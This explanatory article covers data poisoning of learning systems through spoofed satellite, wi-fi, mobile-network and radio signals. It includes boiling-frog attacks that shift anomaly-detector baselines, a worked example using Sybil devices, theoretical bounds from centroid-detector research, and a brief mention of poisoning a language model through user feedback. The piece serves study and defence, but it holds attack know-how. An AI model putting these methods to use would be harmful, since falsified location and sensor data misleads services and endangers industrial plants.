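# Data poisoning through spoofed phone, wi-fi and radio signals

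## What does it mean to poison a learning system through false signals?

Data poisoning is the corruption of the data that a system learns from, so that its later judgements are wrong. The best-known cases involve files, such as misleading emails planted in a spam filter's training data or doctored pictures planted in an image classifier's. Many other systems learn from signals. Map services learn where wi-fi access points are from the phones that pass them, some radios learn when a channel tends to be free, and monitoring software in a water plant learns what the pumps and tanks normally do. All of these systems take in a sensor feed, which is a continuing stream of measurements or reports. Anyone who can falsify the signals behind the feed can influence what the system learns without breaking into the computer where the learning happens.

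NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first poisoning attacks in its taxonomy to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Work on signals followed a year later, when *Attacks on public WLAN-based positioning systems* (2009) described how an attacker could tamper with the database of a commercial wi-fi location service.

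### Spoofing, evasion and poisoning

Spoofing means sending or reporting false signals that a receiver accepts as real. Tampere University's *Compromising Emanations and Sensor Spoofing (Advanced)*, a course text, applies the term to anything that distorts what a sensor measures, whether the interference is acoustic, optical, thermal, mechanical or electromagnetic. Jamming is a cruder attack that drowns out the genuine signal, so the receiver gets nothing it can use. On its own, jamming usually leaves a gap in the data rather than false data, but it combines well with spoofing because a phone that loses its satellite signals falls back on wi-fi, which is easy to imitate. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*, demonstrated that combination against popular location apps. In a replay attack, the attacker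 records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it in another place or at a later time, so the content is authentic but the place or time is wrong.

Evasion and poisoning describe what an attack does to the system that receives a signal. Evasion fools the system during use without changing what it has learned, while poisoning changes what it has learned. NIST distinguishes the two by timing. Evasion attacks target a model already in use, and poisoning attacks target the training stage, when an adversary inserts or modifies part of the training data. This distinction works well for a model that engineers train once and then ship, but less well for one that keeps learning, because it may later train on the inputs it is judging now.

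*IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) describes a case in which the same transmission can be both evasion and poisoning. A small networked radio listens to a channel and uses a neural network to decide whether the channel is free. An adversary commits evasion by transmitting while the radio listens, so that it makes the wrong decision about whether to send. If the radio then saves what it heard and retrains on it, the transmission also becomes poisoning. Even plain jamming can poison the model, because a jammed message goes unacknowledged and this false outcome can enter the data for the next round of training.

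### Baselines and the systems that update them

Online learning means updating a model from new data while it is in use, either after every reading or at intervals. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, study the strict version, in which examples arrive one at a time and the learner adjusts after each:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓ(θₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), (xₜ, yₜ) is the example that has just arrived with its label, ℓ measures the model's error on that example, ∇ℓ is the direction in which moving the parameters would increase the error, and η is the size of the step the learner takes in the opposite direction. The formula doesn't depend on where the example came from, so a false example changes the parameters by the same rule as a true one.

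Many of the systems at risk are anomaly detectors, programs that raise an alarm when a reading is more than a certain distance, the threshold, from a baseline that the system has learned to treat as normal. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyse about the simplest detector there is. Its baseline is the average of n earlier readings, c = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, and it raises an alarm on a new reading x when the distance between x and c exceeds the threshold r (‖x − c‖ > r). The readings that raise no alarm form a ball of radius r around c. An attacker who wants a reading outside the ball to pass can try to move the ball until it contains that reading.

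Real change in the data over time is called concept drift. For example, when a town gets new routers or a factory changes its raw material, last year's baseline is no longer accurate. Systems retrain to follow this drift. In a boiling-frog attack, the attacker disguises poisoning as drift by making each step too small to raise an alarm. How far these steps can move the baseline depends heavily on the attacker's share, the fraction of the training data that the attacker controls.

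### One reading, from phone to decision

*Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (Rye and Levin, 2024) describes how phones supply data to the location services that Apple and Google run. A phone works out its position from the signals of global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) such as GPS and Galileo. Its wi-fi radio also detects nearby access points, each of which repeatedly broadcasts a hardware identifier. The phone periodically sends the provider its own position, the identifiers, and the strength of each access point's signal. A single report does not normally add an access point to the provider's database. The provider adds it, with an estimated location, after enough devices have detected it for long enough.

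Later, a second phone, indoors and without a satellite signal, detects the same access points and queries the server. Google's service computes and returns the phone's position. Apple's returns the stored locations of the access points and up to 400 unrequested neighbours, and the phone calculates its own position. A ride-hailing service then uses the position to pick a driver, or a scooter company uses it to decide whether the rider has left the permitted zone.

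Suppose that the first phone's satellite position was false. Its wi-fi readings are still accurate, so its report links real access points to the wrong place. Liu and Papadimitratos warn that if the victim shares location data, the provider may use the spoofed position to train its wi-fi and mobile-network database. They raise this as a possible consequence; the attacks they demonstrate target the phone's own position. If this does happen, the second phone's owner gets the wrong location, even though they may never have been near a false signal.

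In a factory, sensor readings take a shorter path into a model. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, consider plants where a sensor reports, say, the water level in a tank to a local controller. A server stores the readings, and a detector checks them with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer and does so badly when the input is unlike its training data. The detector raises an alarm only if the gap between the reading and its reproduction stays above a threshold throughout a short window, so a momentary spike doesn't trigger one. The operators retrain the network from time to time on newly collected data, so recent water levels shape its parameters.

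### Three places where false data can persist

The most short-lived is a running position estimate, which is a sort of memory but hardly learning. Navigation software usually blends each new fix with earlier ones and with motion-sensor data, so a false fix still affects the estimate for a little while after the false signal has gone. Genuine fixes then usually correct the error, but if the estimate is far enough off, the software may reject them as outliers. A restart generally clears the error.

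A reference database, such as a map of wi-fi access points, keeps a false entry until newer reports outweigh it or the operator surveys the area again. The error is in a specific row, so someone who knows the right location can correct it. But until then, everyone who looks up that access point gets the wrong location. Rye and Levin presume that Apple's phones store the neighbouring locations they receive for later use, which would also spread copies of the error.

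Kravchik and colleagues note that poisoning samples affect the outcome only indirectly, through the parameters that the model learns in training. Deleting the false readings from the plant's history therefore leaves the trained detector unchanged, and its parameters contain no matching entries to correct. To repair the detector, the operator must retrain it on clean data or roll it back to an earlier saved version. Rolling it back requires some idea of when the poisoning began.

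### Does the error remain when the signal stops?

To tell poisoning from mere spoofing, you can switch off the false signal and give the system genuine input. If its answer is still wrong, the system has been poisoned.

*iPhone and iPod Location Spoofing* (Tippenhauer, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2012), the longer report on work published in 2009, describes one case of spoofing alone and one of poisoning. Both involved Skyhook, the company whose wi-fi database Apple's devices then used. In the first case, the researchers imitated four access points from New York, and an iPod in Europe displayed a position in New York. Skyhook's record of those access points was correct, and the iPod was wrong only because it received the imitated signals in Europe.

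The other case began with a similar trick over a shorter distance. The team made the iPod, which was on the university campus, show a position in the city centre, about a kilometre away. The iPod queried Skyhook over an internet connection from a campus access point that Skyhook had never recorded. The query listed this access point alongside the imitated ones from the centre. Skyhook used customers' queries to extend its map, so it recorded the unknown access point as being in the city centre. When the researchers later connected an iPod to that access point alone, it still showed a position in the city centre.

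The demonstration involved only one access point and one service, at a time when a few queries from one device could apparently create an entry. According to Rye and Levin, Apple and Google now require more corroboration. It is still a very clear example of the principle, because the error remained in the later test, which contained no false signals.

A running estimate needs time to recover from false signals before we can call it poisoned. An error can also persist without any learning. For example, a device that set its clock from a spoofed signal may keep the wrong time, which is a nuisance but not a corrupted model. A lasting error is therefore a reason to check whether the error is in the learned model.

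The opposite mistake, trusting a system because it passes a test, is more serious, because a poisoned system can pass. Kravchik and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the retrained detector misses the planned attack and raises no false alarms on normal data. In their example, an attacker plans to report a very low water level when the tank is full, so that it overflows. Between the poisoning and the overflow, the detector handles ordinary readings as it always did, so an engineer who tests it with them will find nothing wrong. The detector fails only on the input the attacker has in mind, and the engineer seldom knows which input that is.

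### The signals one by one

A GNSS receiver measures when signals from several satellites arrive, and computes its position and the time from the differences. Civilian signals have public formats and mostly carry no proof of origin, so an attacker can construct convincing imitations. Galileo has offered signed navigation messages as an operational service since July 2025, but Liu and Papadimitratos observe that the vast majority of receivers do not support authentication, and that an attacker can still record and replay genuine signals. False signals shift the computed position, the time, or both. GNSS matters more for poisoning than any other signal here, because so many systems treat the satellite position as correct and use it to locate their other data. Maps of wi-fi access points, maps of mobile masts and traffic services all draw on it. The satellite position also tends to outweigh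 other position sources. Liu and Papadimitratos found that when it conflicted with the wi-fi position, the fused position stayed near the spoofed satellite one as long as the satellite geometry looked good.

Wi-fi positioning relies on beacons, the short announcements that access points broadcast. A phone records each access point's identifier and signal strength. Beacons are neither encrypted nor authenticated, and identifiers are public by design, so anyone can copy one. A false beacon changes which access points seem to be nearby. The system that learns from these signals is the provider's location database. The provider cannot simply require better beacons, because the access points belong to households, shops and offices.

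Mobile-network signals are a partial exception. A phone measures which base stations it can detect and how strong their signals are. Phones and modern networks authenticate each other when they connect, but base stations announce themselves before that exchange. An attacker can replay those announcements or set up a rogue base station, and Liu and Papadimitratos cite work in which rogue stations downgrade phones to older, less secure networks. These attacks change the phone's rough estimate of its location, and with it any crowd-sourced database of mast locations that learns from the phone. Mobile signals also serve as a check on wi-fi positioning. The iPhone that Tippenhauer and colleagues tested ignored a wi-fi position in New York because the mobile network placed the phone in Europe, but it accepted a false position a kilometre off, which was within the mobile estimate's margin of error.

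Ships broadcast their identity, position and speed through a system called AIS, and aircraft do the same through ADS-B. The position normally comes from the craft's own GNSS receiver. Anyone who picks up the broadcast relies on the reported position instead of measuring it, and neither standard authenticates the sender. False positions can therefore enter in two ways. A crew or a third party can broadcast a made-up position, or a crew can unknowingly broadcast a wrong one because their ship's GNSS receiver has been spoofed. Traffic archives store these false positions, and detectors that learn the usual routes in order to flag unusual ones can train on them.

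A phone app's report reaches the server as a message, not a radio signal, and the message claims that the phone is in a certain place and moving at a certain speed. The server may authenticate the account and encrypt the connection, but neither step proves that the claim is true. Android's mock-location function, meant for developers testing their apps, lets a phone report any position. An attacker can also run many Sybil devices, which are simulated devices that report as if they were separate real ones, to raise the attacker's share of the reports without buying more phones. Traffic and congestion maps are the obvious examples of systems that learn from such reports.

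Rye and Levin found that Apple's location service required neither a key nor an Apple device, and that a single request could cover access points on two continents. They only read from the database, so their finding concerns privacy. In a service that learns from the queries it receives, as Skyhook's did, equally lax rules would create an opportunity for poisoning.

Two other kinds of input have no sender to authenticate. A radio that checks whether a channel is busy measures energy, which carries no signature. The same is true of what a thermometer or pressure gauge measures. Tampere University says that a device's communication interfaces have encryption, authentication and access control, but its sensors often have no equivalent protection because attacks on them are hard to model and predict.

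### What the attacker can do, and what the attacker knows

Kloft and Laskov express the usual assumption as a file permission. The attacker can "append" new data but cannot "write" over existing data. This suits signals well, but it covers two different cases. Someone who invents phones adds reports to an otherwise unchanged stream, while someone who takes over a water-level sensor replaces the readings it would have delivered. Both add to the stored history, but in the second case nothing from that sensor is left to contradict the false reading. Kravchik and colleagues assume the second case, and add that spare sensors give little protection against it. Spares guard against faults, but an attacker who can reach one sensor can probably reach its neighbours, which sit in the same place and often come from the same supplier.

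An attacker who spoofs a live feed also has to act before seeing later data. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) models an attacker who can alter the current item but knows neither the future items nor the process that generates them. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) explains that to choose a good false reading now, the attacker has to predict both the future data and the future state of the model, including the effect of earlier false readings. Wang and colleagues compare a stronger "semi-online" attacker with a weaker "fully-online" one. The semi-online attacker knows the entire clean stream in advance and can insert a limited number of examples anywhere in it, which nobody who spoofs a live feed can do. The fully-online attacker knows only the past and can insert examples only at fixed positions, which is much closer to the situation of a person who controls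 one phone or sensor.

An attacker who transmits over the air also cannot choose the exact numbers the victim records, as someone editing a file could. The signal reaches the victim's antenna mixed with noise and interference, and the victim receives something slightly different from what the attacker's own equipment picks up. In the attack Sagduyu and colleagues describe, the adversary cannot query the victim's classifier either. It can only watch whether an acknowledgement follows each transmission and infer the rest.

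NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and uses the system as any customer would, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Much of the research on poisoning assumes a white box. Kloft and Laskov defend this assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that security must not rest on keeping the method secret. They also argue that an attacker who listens to the same traffic as the detector can reconstruct roughly the same baseline. Kravchik and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that attackers of industrial plants are often state-sponsored, and they assume the attacker also knows the retraining schedule. An attacker who does not know the schedule has to estimate the longest likely gap between retrainings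 and repeat the poisoning more slowly, so keeping it secret delays the attack but does not stop it.

Real attackers usually know less about a system than a white-box attacker does, so a white-box attack that works in a laboratory is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. For the same reason, a defence that holds against a white-box attacker is strong evidence of safety. Relying on attackers' ignorance would still be a mistake, because Tippenhauer and colleagues got a false entry into Skyhook's database without any description of how Skyhook computed positions.

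Attackers also differ in their goals. Some want a single harmful event, like the overflowing tank, to go unnoticed. Others want the system to perform badly in general, or to raise so many false alarms that the operator switches it off. Attackers of the first kind may turn to poisoning when they can't otherwise avoid detection. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that an attacker who controls only some of the sensors may find it very hard to do real physical damage while evading a neural-network detector, which is a reason to poison the detector's training data beforehand.

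### Why designers accept the risk

Most designers keep retraining their models, even though training once on checked data would prevent all this, because models go out of date, sometimes quickly. Kravchik and colleagues describe two public datasets recorded at different times on the same industrial testbed. The data had drifted so much that a detector trained on the older set was useless on the newer one until it was retrained. They also mention an industrial boiler whose fuel feed follows no standard process, so a model that predicts its mass flow needs regular retraining. Kloft and Laskov note that traffic in computer networks changes with the time of day and with the programs people are running.

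Location databases have the same problem, and they also go out of date because people take their routers with them when they move house. Skyhook sent out vehicles to scan for access points, but surveying was slow and the results aged, so the company also let users submit locations by hand and learned from their queries. Of these sources, it controlled only the vehicles. Relying on them alone would have given it a map with fewer false entries but more outdated ones.

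One compromise between learning from everything and learning nothing is for a detector to keep its whole history, so that each new reading counts for less than the last. Kloft and Laskov cite an earlier result that such a detector is very hard to poison, because the number of false readings an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the attacker has to move the baseline. But the long memory also makes the detector slow to follow legitimate change, so Kloft and Laskov study the version that engineers are more likely to run, which keeps a fixed number of readings and drops an old one whenever a new one comes in.

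## How does a system come to treat false input as normal?

A monitor might count the phones near a site once an hour and raise an alarm when the count is more than 30 above or below its baseline, which starts at 100. If a reading raises no alarm, the monitor treats it as normal and moves the baseline a tenth of the way towards it, so a reading of 110 moves the baseline from 100 to 101. A reading that raises an alarm does not change the baseline.

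Suppose an attacker wants the monitor to accept a count of 250, perhaps to hide a gathering. A sudden 250 would raise an alarm and leave the baseline at 100. So the attacker first reports 130, which passes because the limit is 30 above the baseline. The baseline rises to 103, so the next reading can be 133. Every hour the attacker reports the highest count that will pass, and the baseline rises by another 3. After 40 hours the baseline is 220, and a reading of 250 passes.

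The monitor follows its rule correctly throughout those 40 hours and raises no alarm. The rule compares each reading with the current baseline but doesn't compare that baseline with last week's. Even that comparison wouldn't show that the input was false, because a growing crowd of real people could produce the same 40 counts, and 220 would then be a sensible baseline.

When the attack stops, the readings return to 100, which is 120 below the baseline. The monitor raises an alarm for any reading more than 30 away from the baseline and does not use that reading to update it. This rule keeps out sudden false readings, but it now excludes the true ones, so the baseline stays at 220 until a person intervenes. If the attacker had stopped when the baseline was at 130, the monitor would have accepted the true readings, and within a day they would have brought the baseline back to within three phones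 of 100.

The attacker can do this without silencing any real phones. Thirty Sybil devices added to 100 real phones produce the first reading of 130, and by the fortieth hour the attacker needs 147 Sybil devices. In the first hour the Sybil devices are only 23% of the phones near the site, but they determine the whole reading, so the attacker's share of the readings is 100%.

### When only some of the readings are false

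If the monitor takes its hourly count from ten receivers in rotation and the attacker has taken over three of them, the attacker's share is 0.3. The other seven always report 100. Each false reading still raises the baseline by 3, but each true reading lowers it by a tenth of its distance above 100. A true reading therefore lowers the baseline by only 0.3 when it is at 103, but by 2 when it is at 120. The baseline stops rising when, in each rotation, the true readings lower it as much as the false readings raise it.

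To find that point, let ν be the attacker's share, r the alarm threshold, η the fraction of the difference that the monitor learns from each reading, and d the distance of the baseline above the true value. A fraction ν of the readings push the baseline up by ηr, and the remaining 1 − ν pull it down by ηd, so the average change per reading is

η[νr − (1 − ν)d]

This is zero when

d = r · ν/(1 − ν)

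With a threshold of 30 and a share of 0.3, d is 12.9, and the baseline settles near 113. It never reaches 220, however long the attack continues. The final level doesn't depend on the learning speed η, so a monitor that learns more slowly reaches the same level, only later.

If the attacker controls six receivers out of ten, the baseline rises past 145, the level implied by the formula's distance of 45. After about 27 readings it passes 130, which puts the true readings of 100 more than 30 away. The monitor then rejects them as anomalies and updates the baseline only from the false ones. With no true readings to lower it, the baseline keeps rising, and about 50 readings later the monitor accepts a count of 250. Meanwhile, only the true readings, four in ten, raise alarms. An operator who investigates may well conclude that the four receivers the attacker doesn't control are faulty.

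If the false readings are evenly spread over time, the dividing line is a share of one half, where ν/(1 − ν) equals 1 and the balance point lies at the alarm threshold. An attacker who can choose the hours needs a much smaller share. Eleven false readings in a row take the baseline from 100 to 133, where the monitor rejects the true readings, and eleven hours are less than 7% of a week. A chance run of false readings can have the same effect. If they arrive at random with a share of 0.3, a run of six occurs about once in 2,000 readings, or in under three months of hourly counts, and lifts the baseline from 113 to above 130. A low average share over a month is therefore little protection if the monitor gives most weight to recent readings, and in this one a reading loses about two-thirds of its influence within ten hours.

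### Scatter in the true readings

Real counts don't stay at 100. If the honest receivers report 80 in quiet hours and 120 in busy ones, half the time each, the average is still 100 and the monitor accepts both values at first. With a share of 0.3, the attacker pushes the baseline towards 113 as before. Once the baseline passes 110, the quiet readings of 80 are more than 30 away from it, so the monitor rejects them. The true readings it still accepts are all 120, so their average has risen by 20. The monitor also accepts fewer true readings, which raises the attacker's share of the accepted readings from 0.30 to 0.46. With 120 as the true value and 0.46 as the share, the balance formula gives a baseline near 146 instead of 113.

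Scatter also lowers the share the attacker needs to escape altogether. In this example it falls from a half to a third, because above a third the baseline passes 150 and the monitor rejects the busy readings as well. Kloft and Laskov describe the same effect in general terms, saying that the baseline moves faster once the attacker has moved it far enough for the monitor to start rejecting honest data.

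Scatter in the honest readings gives the defender an earlier warning, since half of them raise alarms as soon as the baseline passes 110. But scatter also helps the attacker. Engineers usually set the threshold wide enough to cover normal variation, and the attacker's step is always a fixed fraction of the threshold, so each false reading can move the baseline further at a site with erratic counts.

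### The centroid detector

A phone count is a single number, but many detectors judge several measurements together, such as the signal strengths of a dozen access points. Each reading is then a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. Kloft and Laskov study their detector, a ball of radius r around a centre c, in such a space. It learns only from the points inside the ball. If it stores n points and drops an old one for each new one, the update rule is

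cᵢ₊₁ = cᵢ + (xᵢ − x_old)/n

Here xᵢ is the new point and x_old is the point it replaces. The designer can choose to drop the oldest point, a random point, or the point nearest to the new one. A fourth option is to store only the centre and subtract it in place of x_old, which gives cᵢ₊₁ = cᵢ + (xᵢ − cᵢ)/n. The phone monitor uses this fourth rule in one dimension, with n = 10 and r = 30.

The radius r stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov consider this realistic because operators usually set the threshold by hand after looking at false alarms. They add that attackers could also poison a learned radius.

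To move the ball towards a target A, the best false point lies on the straight line from the centre to A, right at the edge of the ball:

xᵢ = cᵢ + r·a

where a is the direction from the original centre to A, as a vector of length one. A point closer in would move the centre less, a point off the line would waste part of the movement sideways, and the detector would reject a point further out. For the phone monitor, the best false point is the baseline plus 30.

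Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the relative displacement

Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀)·a / r

which is the distance the centre has moved towards the target after i false points, expressed in radii. Getting 250 phones accepted means moving the baseline by 120, a displacement of 4.

### Long and short memories

The earliest analysis of this detector concerned a version that forgets nothing. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, trace it to work on virus and intrusion detection by Nelson in 2005 and by Nelson and Joseph in 2006. If the detector starts with n points and keeps every point it accepts, the next false point has a weight of about 1/(n + i), where i is the number of false points already in the store. The attacker's own earlier points add to the mass that the later ones have to move. The steps therefore shrink, and their sum grows only as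 a logarithm. Kloft and Laskov give the result as

Dᵢ ≤ ln(1 + i/n), or equivalently i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

so the amount of false data grows exponentially with the displacement. With a fixed window, each false point keeps the weight 1/n no matter how many came before, and under the fourth update rule the displacement is simply

Dᵢ = i/n

For a detector that starts with 1,000 stored points, the two formulas give these numbers of false points:

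| Displacement | Fixed window | Unlimited memory (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,413 |

For small displacements, the choice of memory hardly affects the attacker. At a tenth of a radius, the figures are 100 and 105. Unlimited memory protects well only against targets that are far from normal. The phone attack, at 4 radii, would take at least 536 hours instead of 40 if the monitor started with ten stored readings and kept every reading.

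A monitor that keeps all its past counts in its average responds slowly to real change. After a year of hourly counts, it would need another year to move halfway to a new level. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed window as a compromise. Doubling the window doubles both the number of false points the attacker needs and the time the detector takes to follow real drift.

Kloft and Laskov's results for the other ways of dropping old points are no better for the defender. Dropping a random point leads to the same linear progress on average, and dropping the oldest also lets the attacker plan ahead. When the rule is to drop the nearest neighbour, a false point tends to displace a similar point, often an earlier false one, and the honest points elsewhere stay in the store. The attacker's progress was still linear in tests on artificial data with 100 stored points, 500 false points and between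 2 and 100 dimensions, and its speed depended on the number of dimensions. With few dimensions the rule was about as safe as unlimited memory, but with many it was worse than the simple fixed window. Stored points are far apart in a high-dimensional space, so an attacker can make a lot of progress even by replacing the nearest one. This is a problem for detectors that combine many sensors, because more measurements usually mean more dimensions.

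### Limits on the attacker's share and on false alarms

All of these figures assume that the attacker supplies every point. For an attacker with a share ν of the points, Kloft and Laskov prove that the average displacement under the best attack is

E(Dᵢ) = (1 − aᵢ) · ν/(1 − ν), where aᵢ = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ

As i grows, aᵢ shrinks to zero and the displacement approaches ν/(1 − ν). This limit is the same balance point as in the phone monitor, measured in radii instead of phones. With a share of 5%, the centre moves at most about 0.053 radii on average. Kloft and Laskov regard this as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one, because no amount of false data lets an attacker reach a target further away. A simulation with a 5% share, 100,000 stored points and 500,000 steps followed the predicted curve closely.

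The guarantee depends on several assumptions, most of which fit sensor feeds poorly. The theorem gives an average displacement, and with a short memory the actual displacement can be well above it. At a share of 0.3, the paper's limit on the variance allows a standard deviation of about a third of a radius when n is 10, but only about a thirtieth when n is 1,000. The theorem also assumes that false points arrive at random, not in bursts, that the honest data keep the same average throughout (no concept drift), and that the detector accepts every honest point, wherever the centre has moved. Without that last assumption, the phone monitor's centre keeps moving away at a share of 0.6 instead of settling at the 1.5 radii that the formula predicts.

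Kloft and Laskov drop the last assumption in a second theorem and put a safeguard in its place. The detector now rejects honest points outside the ball, but if it rejects more than a fraction α of them, the operator treats this as an attack and restores a safe earlier state. The limit becomes

E(Dᵢ) ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For a small α this is almost the same as before. With ν = 0.3 and α = 0.005, it rises from 0.429 radii to 0.436, a difference of a fifth of a phone for the phone monitor. The safeguard works because a baseline cannot keep drifting without putting honest readings out of range, and those readings then raise alarms. With the scattered counts of 80 and 120, half of the honest readings would raise alarms as soon as the baseline passed 110. That is a hundred times the permitted rate, so the operator would reset the monitor.

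To apply the safeguard, however, someone has to know which rejected readings are honest. In a live feed, a rejected reading could be a clumsy attack or a true reading that the baseline has moved away from. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, and letting the detector learn from it only once there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. They designed this for busy networks, which produce a lot of data in a day. The phone monitor would collect 24 readings in that time, far too few to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from zero.

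### The test on web traffic

To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 requests to web servers at a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin over ten days and sampled 2,950 of them as normal data. The attacks were 69 examples of 20 known exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. An attack succeeded when the detector accepted the exploit as a normal request.

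The researchers first gave the attacker full control, against a detector that stored 250 requests and dropped the nearest neighbour of each new one. The attack progressed linearly, but at about half the speed the theory predicts for the simple window. They attributed the difference to the approximations needed to turn ideal points into valid requests. The attacker had to overwrite between 2% and 35% of the stored data, depending on the exploit. These figures are low because the exploits were already close to normal traffic. In a related measurement with 1,000 stored requests, the exploits were 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the ball, whereas the phone attack has to cover 4 radii.

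Solving the limit for ν gives D/(1 + D), the share of the traffic an attacker would need for each exploit. This ranged from 5.5% for the nearest exploit to 15.2% for the farthest. Simulated attacks on these two agreed well with the predictions. For the farthest exploit, an attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic but failed with 14%. For the nearest, 6% was enough and 4.5% was not.

In the same data, the experimenters looked for a practical alarm limit using 500 clean requests that the detector had not been trained on. A limit of 0.5% false alarms was high enough not to interrupt normal operation and low enough for the predictions to hold. Operators seldom have a set of requests known to be genuine, as the experimenters did here.

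Theory and experiment agree impressively, but the design of the experiment almost guaranteed that the theory's assumptions would hold. Kloft and Laskov drew the honest requests at random from a fixed pool, so the normal traffic did not drift, and they mixed in the false requests at a constant rate. The results confirm the formula for a stable system under a steady attack, but the experiment did not test how the detector would have coped with the ten days in their original order, when mornings and weekends would also have moved the baseline. The formulas also don't apply to neural-network detectors, which have no single centre to track.

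A defender rarely knows which exploit is coming, and so can't measure its distance from the ball of data that the detector treats as normal. In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a dissertation at Purdue University, Bhargava sets out to estimate the smallest number of poison samples an attacker should expect to need for an unknown attack. The estimate is meant to help defenders decide whether a detector is worth the risk.

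### Later theory

More recent work gives guarantees against any attack, rather than finding the best attack on one detector. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider an attacker who watches the learner at every step and adapts each false point to what the learner has learned so far. Earlier guarantees covered attackers who corrupt a dataset once, before training. Their main motivation is a language model that learns from the feedback of unknown users, but they also analyse a learner that keeps a running average. It follows the same rule as the phone monitor, apart from random noise that they add as a defence.

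In their method, the analyst chooses a function λ that assigns a number to every possible state of the model. For every state and every false point the attacker may use, the analyst adds the damage in that state to the expected change in λ at the next step. The highest total is an upper limit on the long-run average damage, because once the process settles into a steady pattern, the rises and falls in λ cancel out and only the damage remains. Any choice of λ gives a valid limit, so the analyst looks for the lowest one. In tests on image classifiers with attackers' shares of 1% to 5%, the damage from three kinds of attack always stayed below the calculated limit.

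For the running average, Bose and colleagues require false points to stay within a fixed distance of the true mean, whereas Kloft and Laskov only require them to stay within a fixed distance of the current baseline, which moves. In the phone monitor, a fixed limit would stop the baseline from running away, because the runaway depends on the alarm threshold moving with the baseline. If the attacker could never report more than 130, controlling 30% of the reports would take the baseline to 109, and controlling 60% would take it to 118. Even full control would not take it above 130. But a fixed limit depends on the defender knowing the true mean, and systems retrain precisely because that mean changes. Limits on how far a baseline may drift aim to provide some of this protection while still letting the baseline change.

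A result from control theory explains why this knowledge has to come from outside the data. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) deals with controllers that engineers design directly from recorded measurements, without a physical model of the plant. If an attacker can change the unprotected data at will, any detector that passes some clean dataset must also pass some poisoned one, because the attacker can make one plant's records identical to another's clean records. A detector that sees only the records cannot tell them apart. Similarly, the phone monitor's 40 rising counts could come from a crowd or from an attacker. Extra sensors do not guarantee detection, because without a model of the plant nobody knows how their readings should be related. To get a guarantee, the designer has to assume something about the attack, for example that it leaves a sufficiently long part of the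 record untouched. Kloft and Laskov make this kind of assumption when they start their detector on purely honest data.

Another type of attack does not need small steps. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes an attacker who multiplies and shifts each sensor reading as it arrives, using a rule that leaves the anomaly score unchanged whatever the data. Lowering the alarm threshold therefore does not help to tell poisoned data from clean data. However, the paper assumes a white-box attacker who knows the true dynamics of the plant, how the engineers design the controller and the exact definition of the score.

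### Does the limit hold for a local transmitter?

In this theory, an attacker who controls a small share of the input can move the baseline only a short way. Kloft and Laskov argue that on a busy website, the 5% to 20% of traffic an attacker would need could be prohibitively expensive. They do not say what share would be realistic in other applications, and they do not discuss radio. There is good reason to think the limit protects radio systems much less, but this is an inference from their formula, not an experimental finding.

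Radio data are tied to places, so an attacker can supply most of the data for one place with relatively few reports. Suppose a location service receives 100,000 genuine reports an hour from a city, 100 of them from one square. An attacker who adds 150 false reports from that square controls 0.15% of the city's data and 60% of the square's. If the service learned a single baseline for the whole city, the limit would be 0.0015 radii, too small to make the attack worthwhile. But a map of access points stores a separate position for each one, and a phone counter needs a separate baseline for each site. The formula therefore uses the 60% share, which is above the point where the phone monitor runs away.

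A transmitter that spoofs satellite signals can make false data an even larger share of the readings without inventing any phones. Every receiver that accepts the false signal reports a false position, so real phones in range supply false data instead of contradicting it. While the transmitter is on, the local share could be close to 100%. This also weakens the false-alarm safeguard, which relies on the monitor rejecting true readings once the baseline has moved away from them. At a share of 95%, only one reading in twenty is true, and if the monitor rejects 0.5% of those, it raises one alarm per 4,000 readings. At 100%, there are no true readings left to trigger these alarms.

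Places that receive few reports are probably the most exposed. At a spot that receives ten honest reports a day, a window of 1,000 reports takes more than three months to fill, but someone with many Sybil devices could fill it in an afternoon if the service accepted their reports at that rate.

Some things favour the defender. Phones that leave the transmitter's range report correctly again, and a fixed access point may have hundreds of honest visitors after the attacker has gone. Their reports will correct the entry unless the service's data has become so wrong that it rejects them. A service can also compare neighbouring places, since a square whose phone count doubles while the surrounding streets stay the same is suspicious. To defeat that check, the attacker would have to falsify the surroundings too, which brings the share needed closer to that for a whole district. A service that waits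 for reports from many devices over several weeks forces the attacker to keep transmitting for as long, at some risk of discovery. How well these defences work depends on how finely the service divides its data, which operators rarely publish.

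## What has been shown on wi-fi, phone and radio systems?

Since 2009, researchers have used false signals to attack wi-fi maps, a traffic map and radios that look for free channels. Some of these attacks poisoned the system, while others fooled it only while the false signal lasted. The papers' labels don't reliably distinguish the two, because some papers use "poisoning" for any attack that falsifies the input to a learning system, whether or not the system learns from that input.

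### Wi-fi positioning

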